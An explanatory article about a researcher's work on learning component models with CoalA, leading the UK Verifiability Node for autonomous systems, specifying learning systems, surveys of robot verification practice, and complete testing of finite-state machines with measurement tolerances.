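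The classic algorithm, L*, learns a system as a single block. Two papers from 2023 showed how to learn it in parts, but with restrictions. Mousavi wrote one with his former supervisor Groote, Faezeh Labbaf and Hossein Hojjat, and it covered only parts that never take steps together. The other, by Thomas Neele and Matteo Sammartino, allowed shared steps but required knowing in advance which actions belonged to which part. Neele, Sammartino and Mousavi then joined Léo Henry to remove both restrictions in the prize-winning work on CoalA.

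Henry and colleagues illustrate the method with a system of four actions, which can be recast as a ticket machine. A payment unit accepts a coin or a card and then signals "paid". A printer waits for "paid" and then prints. "Paid" is a shared action, so it happens only when both units are ready for it. CoalA is given the four actions but not the number of units.

It starts by assigning each action to a component of its own:

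1. "Paid" fails when tried alone, but a counterexample shows that "coin, paid" works. A component that sees only "paid" can't tell these two sequences apart, so CoalA creates one that sees both "coin" and "paid".
2. The next counterexample is "card, paid". A further component for "card" and "paid" isn't enough. When "paid" is tried alone, the coin component sees the same thing as in "card, paid", and the card component sees the same thing as in "coin, paid". Both sequences are possible, so neither component can rule out "paid" alone. CoalA therefore puts "coin", "card" and "paid" together.
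3. The last counterexample is "coin, paid, print". CoalA can link "print" to either "paid" or "coin", and both choices look equally good at this point. Linking it to "paid" recovers the two real units. Linking it to "coin" leads to a correct model with unnecessary connections.

Henry and colleagues proved that, if the equivalence queries are answered correctly, the process always ends with components whose combined behaviour equals the system's. They do not guarantee that these components match the ones the system's designers built.

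CoalA's largest reductions in membership queries, up to five orders of magnitude, came on highly concurrent systems. In the largest example, a model of producers and consumers with 30,344 states, L* needed about 223 million membership queries and CoalA needed 2,454. If each query took a second on a real machine, L* would take about seven years and CoalA about 41 minutes. CoalA also reduced the number of equivalence queries from 193 to 34.

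CoalA gained much less on 328 systems derived from Petri nets, a graphical notation for processes. Most of these systems do one thing after another, so splitting them into components saves little, and CoalA needed more equivalence queries than L*. CoalA also needs extra queries to discover the components. On the two realistic models in the study, it used about two to ten times as many membership queries as an earlier tool that was given the division into components.

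CoalA sometimes took longer than L* despite making fewer queries. On a cloud-management model with 3,858 states, CoalA took 233 seconds and L* took 13, although L* made nearly 500 times as many membership queries. CoalA spends most of its time calling a logic solver to build the model of each component. The experiments used a simulated system that answered at once, which favours L*. Henry and colleagues expect L* to be much slower on real equipment, where each query takes time.

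## Leading the UK research node on verifying autonomous systems

In November 2020, Mousavi took charge of the Verifiability Node, a £3 million project to improve the verification of autonomous systems. It was planned to last 42 months. He began it at Leicester and continued it after moving to King's.

The Node was one of six in the £33 million TAS programme. The others worked on resilience, trust, functionality, security, and governance and regulation. A central Hub coordinated the nodes.

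At the start, the Node drew on five UK universities and on disciplines from mechanical engineering to ethics, according to *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems*, an announcement by RoboStar, a robotics software group at York. Ana Cavalcanti and Jim Woodcock led the work at York, and Rob Hierons led it at Sheffield. Their task was to define notations for describing robots and give each an exact meaning, so that proof and testing tools could share the same descriptions. The University of York's *Trustworthy Autonomous System* names Cavalcanti and Woodcock as leaders of the whole project alongside Mousavi.

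Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis at Manchester specialise in verifying programs that reason about goals and rules. Bilal Kaddouh and Rob Richardson at Leeds build robots, including drones. Effie Lai-Chong Law at Durham studies how people use technology such as chatbots. At King's, Jan Oliver Ringert works on model-based software engineering and Ivan Tyukin on the mathematics of AI.

### Why reliability is not enough

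Mousavi, Cavalcanti and nine colleagues set out the reasoning behind the Node in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (2023). People tend to trust an ordinary machine if it works reliably. If a machine makes its own decisions, they also want to know whether those decisions are meant to serve them. The paper's term for this is beneficiality, taken from a 2021 book chapter that Fisher co-wrote.

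Their example is the robot in the 1984 film *The Terminator*. The better such a robot works, the more people it kills, so everyone else would prefer it to be unreliable. They also cite real cars whose software let them pollute more than the law allows.

Beneficiality is harder to check than reliability because it concerns the reasons for an action as well as the action itself. If a program stores its goals and rules explicitly, a verifier can check whether it ever chooses an action for the wrong reason. A neural network doesn't store them explicitly, so a verifier has to judge it mostly by what it does. The emissions tests had the same limitation, since measuring exhaust can't prove intent.

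Mousavi and colleagues also argue that no single technique can verify an autonomous system. Such a system may make some decisions by following fixed code, others by adapting to feedback, and others by weighing goals against changing circumstances. Engineers therefore need a mixture of proof, testing, simulation, monitoring and statistical methods, and a way to combine the results, which is difficult when each method uses a different kind of model.

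Suppose three teams check whether a driverless bus, travelling at 10 metres per second, will stop for a pedestrian. The vision team shows that the camera detects pedestrians at least 20 metres away. The planning team shows that the bus starts to brake within half a second, or 5 metres, of a detection. The braking team shows that the bus then stops within 10 metres. Together these results suggest that the bus stops with 5 metres to spare.

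But suppose the vision team counts a detection from the first video frame that shows a pedestrian, while the planner waits until the pedestrian has been in view for one second. The bus then travels another 10 metres before the planner's half-second begins, and needs 25 metres to stop. Each team's result is correct by its own definition, yet the bus hits the pedestrian.

A common semantic basis is meant to expose such mismatches by translating the different models into one mathematical form, in which "detection" must mean the same thing everywhere. The York researchers use Unifying Theories of Programming, which treats programs in different notations as relations between what can be observed before and after they run. They have built it into Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

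### A store of verified components

The Node's long-term vision was a "verified autonomy store", where developers could obtain components that had already passed extensive checks. Each package would contain the software, its design models, the platforms and environments that suit it, the properties it should have and the evidence that it has them. The store would automatically recheck any component that someone changed, and would add new evidence, such as test results from robots in use.

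A company building a delivery drone might download a collision-avoidance component with evidence that it works on drones weighing up to five kilograms. If the company's drone weighed eight kilograms, the store should reject the combination or require new evidence, because a heavier drone may take longer to stop. Mousavi and colleagues hoped such reuse would reduce verification costs, which they called "prohibitively high". They presented the store as a possible result of their research and did not report building one.

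The research had three areas. Foundational work was to connect the notations, their meanings and the tools. Work on verification techniques covered physical control, neural networks and programs that reason with explicit rules. The third, "bridging the gap", was to bring the methods to real robots and the people who use them.

The partners shared two case studies, a firefighting drone and a robotic arm that helps people get dressed. The team planned to extend the drone so that it could communicate and interact with others. The arm shows why one kind of model isn't enough, because it has to control its force on a sleeve, choose the next movement and respond when the person pulls away.

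### What the Node had reported by 2023

Mousavi and colleagues listed results from the Node's first years and cited publications for most of them. The author lists show which ones he worked on himself:

| Result | Researchers on the cited work | Mousavi a co-author? |
|---|---|---|
| Languages for stating properties and the conditions in which a robot will work | Cavalcanti and others | No |
| A common mathematical meaning for different notations | Woodcock, Cavalcanti and others | No |
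| Learning models of whole product families | Damasceno, Mousavi and Simão | Yes |
| Machine learning to make testing more efficient | Türker, Hierons, Mousavi and Tyukin | Yes |
| Monitoring a system for anomalies, as in the emissions tests | Biewer, Hermanns, Mousavi and others | Yes |
| A general framework for monitoring autonomous systems | Fisher, Dennis and others | No |
| Formal checks of road-junction rules and ethical decisions | Dennis, Fisher and others | No |

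The work with Türker is about testing a machine whose current state is unknown. The tester needs a sequence of inputs that brings it to a known state. On the ticket machine, pressing "cancel" and waiting should always lead back to idle. Such sequences can be hard to find for larger systems, and the team used reinforcement learning, which improves by trial and error, to search for them.

Some of these results draw heavily on earlier research. The works cited for the common mathematical meaning date from 2004 and 2016. The paper on product families appeared in early 2021, so most of its research was probably done before the Node began. The emissions research also began earlier.

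For the dressing robot, the team reported combining several models into one specification, but it did not report verifying the whole robot or the whole drone. The Node also contributed to two IEEE standards, one on the transparency of autonomous systems and one on designing them to fail safely. Dennis co-wrote a paper on the first standard, and Fisher co-wrote one on the second.

### Specifying systems that learn

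Mousavi and Luc Moreau, a colleague in his department, wrote about machine learning for a wider audience in *Trustworthiness by design* (Moreau and Mousavi, 2024). They observe that engineers often specify machine-learning applications by measures of optimisation and efficiency instead of by requirements that reflect stakeholders' needs.

For example, a pedestrian detector that finds the person in 990 of 1,000 test images scores 99 percent. If 20 of the images show wheelchair users and all ten misses are among them, the detector overlooks half of the wheelchair users, yet its score is the same as if the misses were spread evenly. A requirement based on the needs of people crossing the road would set a minimum detection rate for each group.

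Nearly the same wording appears in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), an earlier roadmap by 15 researchers from across the TAS programme, including both men, so the view isn't Mousavi's alone. The researchers developed the roadmap from a workshop in September 2021. They mention AI systems that appeared to detect COVID-19 in medical images but owed their accuracy to irrelevant features of the images.

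Specifying learned components by a score makes sense because engineers often use machine learning where nobody can write rules, such as for what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can still state how often the detector may miss a pedestrian, at what distance and in what weather.

Written rules can also be difficult to use as specifications. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the UK Highway Code, which tells an overtaking driver to return to the left as early as possible without cutting in. Returning earlier makes cutting in more likely, and the rule gives no distance for either. In another example, a warehouse robot must never hit a wall. People assume that walls don't move, but a program that builds a controller from this requirement may report that no controller can satisfy it, because a wall might move and hit the robot.

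Moreau and Mousavi also consider checks at design time "only a partial solution" for systems that learn and adapt. If a drone learns a new landing manoeuvre after delivery, its behaviour is no longer quite what the engineers checked. They want to combine design-time checks with checks during operation, and say more research is needed on how.

Monitoring during operation also has limits, because it depends on a specification of what counts as dangerous and the alarm has to come early enough. If a bus needs 10 metres to stop, a correct alarm raised 8 metres from the hazard is too late.

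### How far the research had reached practice

Mousavi had helped to survey the research that the Node set out to improve. For *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz started from 26 papers selected with the help of experts. They searched three academic databases and asked 65 specialists to check the search; eight sent detailed comments. The search produced 10,735 studies. They narrowed these to 195 by reading the titles and then the abstracts, and classified the remaining studies by models, measures, tools and evidence of use.

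Only 20 of the 195 studies included an evaluation in an industrial setting. About a third measured a method's efficiency, effectiveness or coverage, and apart from basic measures such as running time, most measures were each used in only one study. A company choosing between two methods would therefore struggle to learn which finds more faults for the same effort.

Formal verification was by far the most common approach, and model-based testing, Mousavi's speciality, was the least common. Among the papers on robots in general, 23 percent simply applied an existing model checker, usually to a small example. Araujo and colleagues found particularly little work on cooperating robots, including only one industrial study.

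Practitioners' habits were very different. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers of autonomous systems and users of model-based software engineering for *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*. Of the 110 participants, 34 said how they checked autonomous components during development. Simulation-based testing was the most common method at 20 percent, followed by unit and integration testing at 19 percent and manual reviews at 18 percent. Automated model analysis, which includes model checking, was the least common at 3 percent.

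These percentages are probably shares of all the methods ticked, because no whole number of people makes 19 percent of 34. The 3 percent may therefore represent just one person or a few. The sample also leans towards the space industry, with 40 percent of respondents, compared with 9 percent for the car industry. Automated analysis had a larger share, 10 percent, when respondents were asked how they checked their models rather than the finished components.

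Even with these reservations, the method researchers wrote about most seems to have been among those developers used least. But the developers answered the survey between April and June 2019, and the review's searches also end in that year, so both describe the field before the Node began and can't show what the Node changed. The survey also found machine learning in only 12 percent of the autonomous components, a figure that may well be out of date.

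More recent work still relies heavily on simulation. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) examined 247 papers on testing robots and counted 43 on simulation-based testing and 13 on real-world testing. Their review covers only tests that run the software, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those of Araujo and colleagues.

Some projects now combine methods in the way the Node proposed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a robot for grasping space debris, whose developers used proofs, monitoring, simulation and physical tests. Transferring results from simulation to hardware remains an open problem for that robot. For a home-assistance robot, the open problems are the variety of people it serves and the changes in their homes.

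AI models can now write machine-checked proofs about software, which should lower the cost of verifying software libraries that Mousavi and colleagues described as prohibitive. But proofs about software are not enough to verify an autonomous system. A proof that the bus will stop also depends on assumptions about its brakes, its camera and the people in the road, and someone has to check those assumptions.

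### Error margins and quantum software

Mousavi has since turned to testing quantum software, with two grants from EPSRC, the UK's funder of engineering research. One funds Verified Simulation for Large Quantum Systems. The other, part of a project on robust and reliable quantum computing, funds work on using models to monitor and calibrate quantum computations. Measuring the result of a quantum program generally gives a random outcome, so a tester has to run the program many times and decide whether the spread of outcomes is close enough to the expected spread.

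*Complete FSM Testing Using Strong Separability* (Hierons and Mousavi, 2025) addresses the general problem of testing when "close enough" is the best one can ask for. An FSM, or finite-state machine, is here a transition system in which each input produces one output and leads to one next state. The paper acknowledges both the Node and the quantum simulation grant, though its worked example is a thermostat.

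They aim for a complete set of tests, meaning that every faulty implementation with up to a chosen number of states will fail at least one. A limit of four or five states excludes a ticket machine that fails only after its ten-thousandth sale, because it would need thousands of extra states to count the sales.

The thermostat has two states and accepts two inputs:

| State | Response to "read" | Response to "switch" |
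|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 19 °C | "on" |
| Heater on | 20 °C | "off" |

Suppose the tester accepts temperature errors of up to 0.5 °C. A reading of 19.5 °C is then acceptable in either state, so the tester can't use "read" to identify the state. "Switch" works because "on" and "off" are never close. Hierons and Mousavi call two states strongly separable if some sequence of inputs distinguishes them in this way, with no response acceptable for both. With a tolerance of 0.4 °C, "read" would be enough, since no temperature is that close to both 19 and 20.

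The standard method builds each test from inputs that reach a state, inputs that try something there, and inputs that identify the state reached. If it uses "read" for the last part, none of its tests for this thermostat presses "switch" more than twice. It therefore misses a faulty device that first gives a wrong answer at the third press. Using "switch" instead produces three tests:

- read, switch;
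- switch, read, switch;
- switch, switch, switch.

The last one catches the faulty device. Hierons and Mousavi proved that their adapted method always gives a complete set if every pair of states in the specification is strongly separable. For a specification with n states, the inputs that separate a pair never need to be longer than n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for ten states. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of extra states the tester allows for. As far as Hierons and Mousavi know, theirs is the first method to produce complete tests for models with measured quantities. They plan to use the same idea in automata learning to infer models of systems whose outputs can be measured only approximately.
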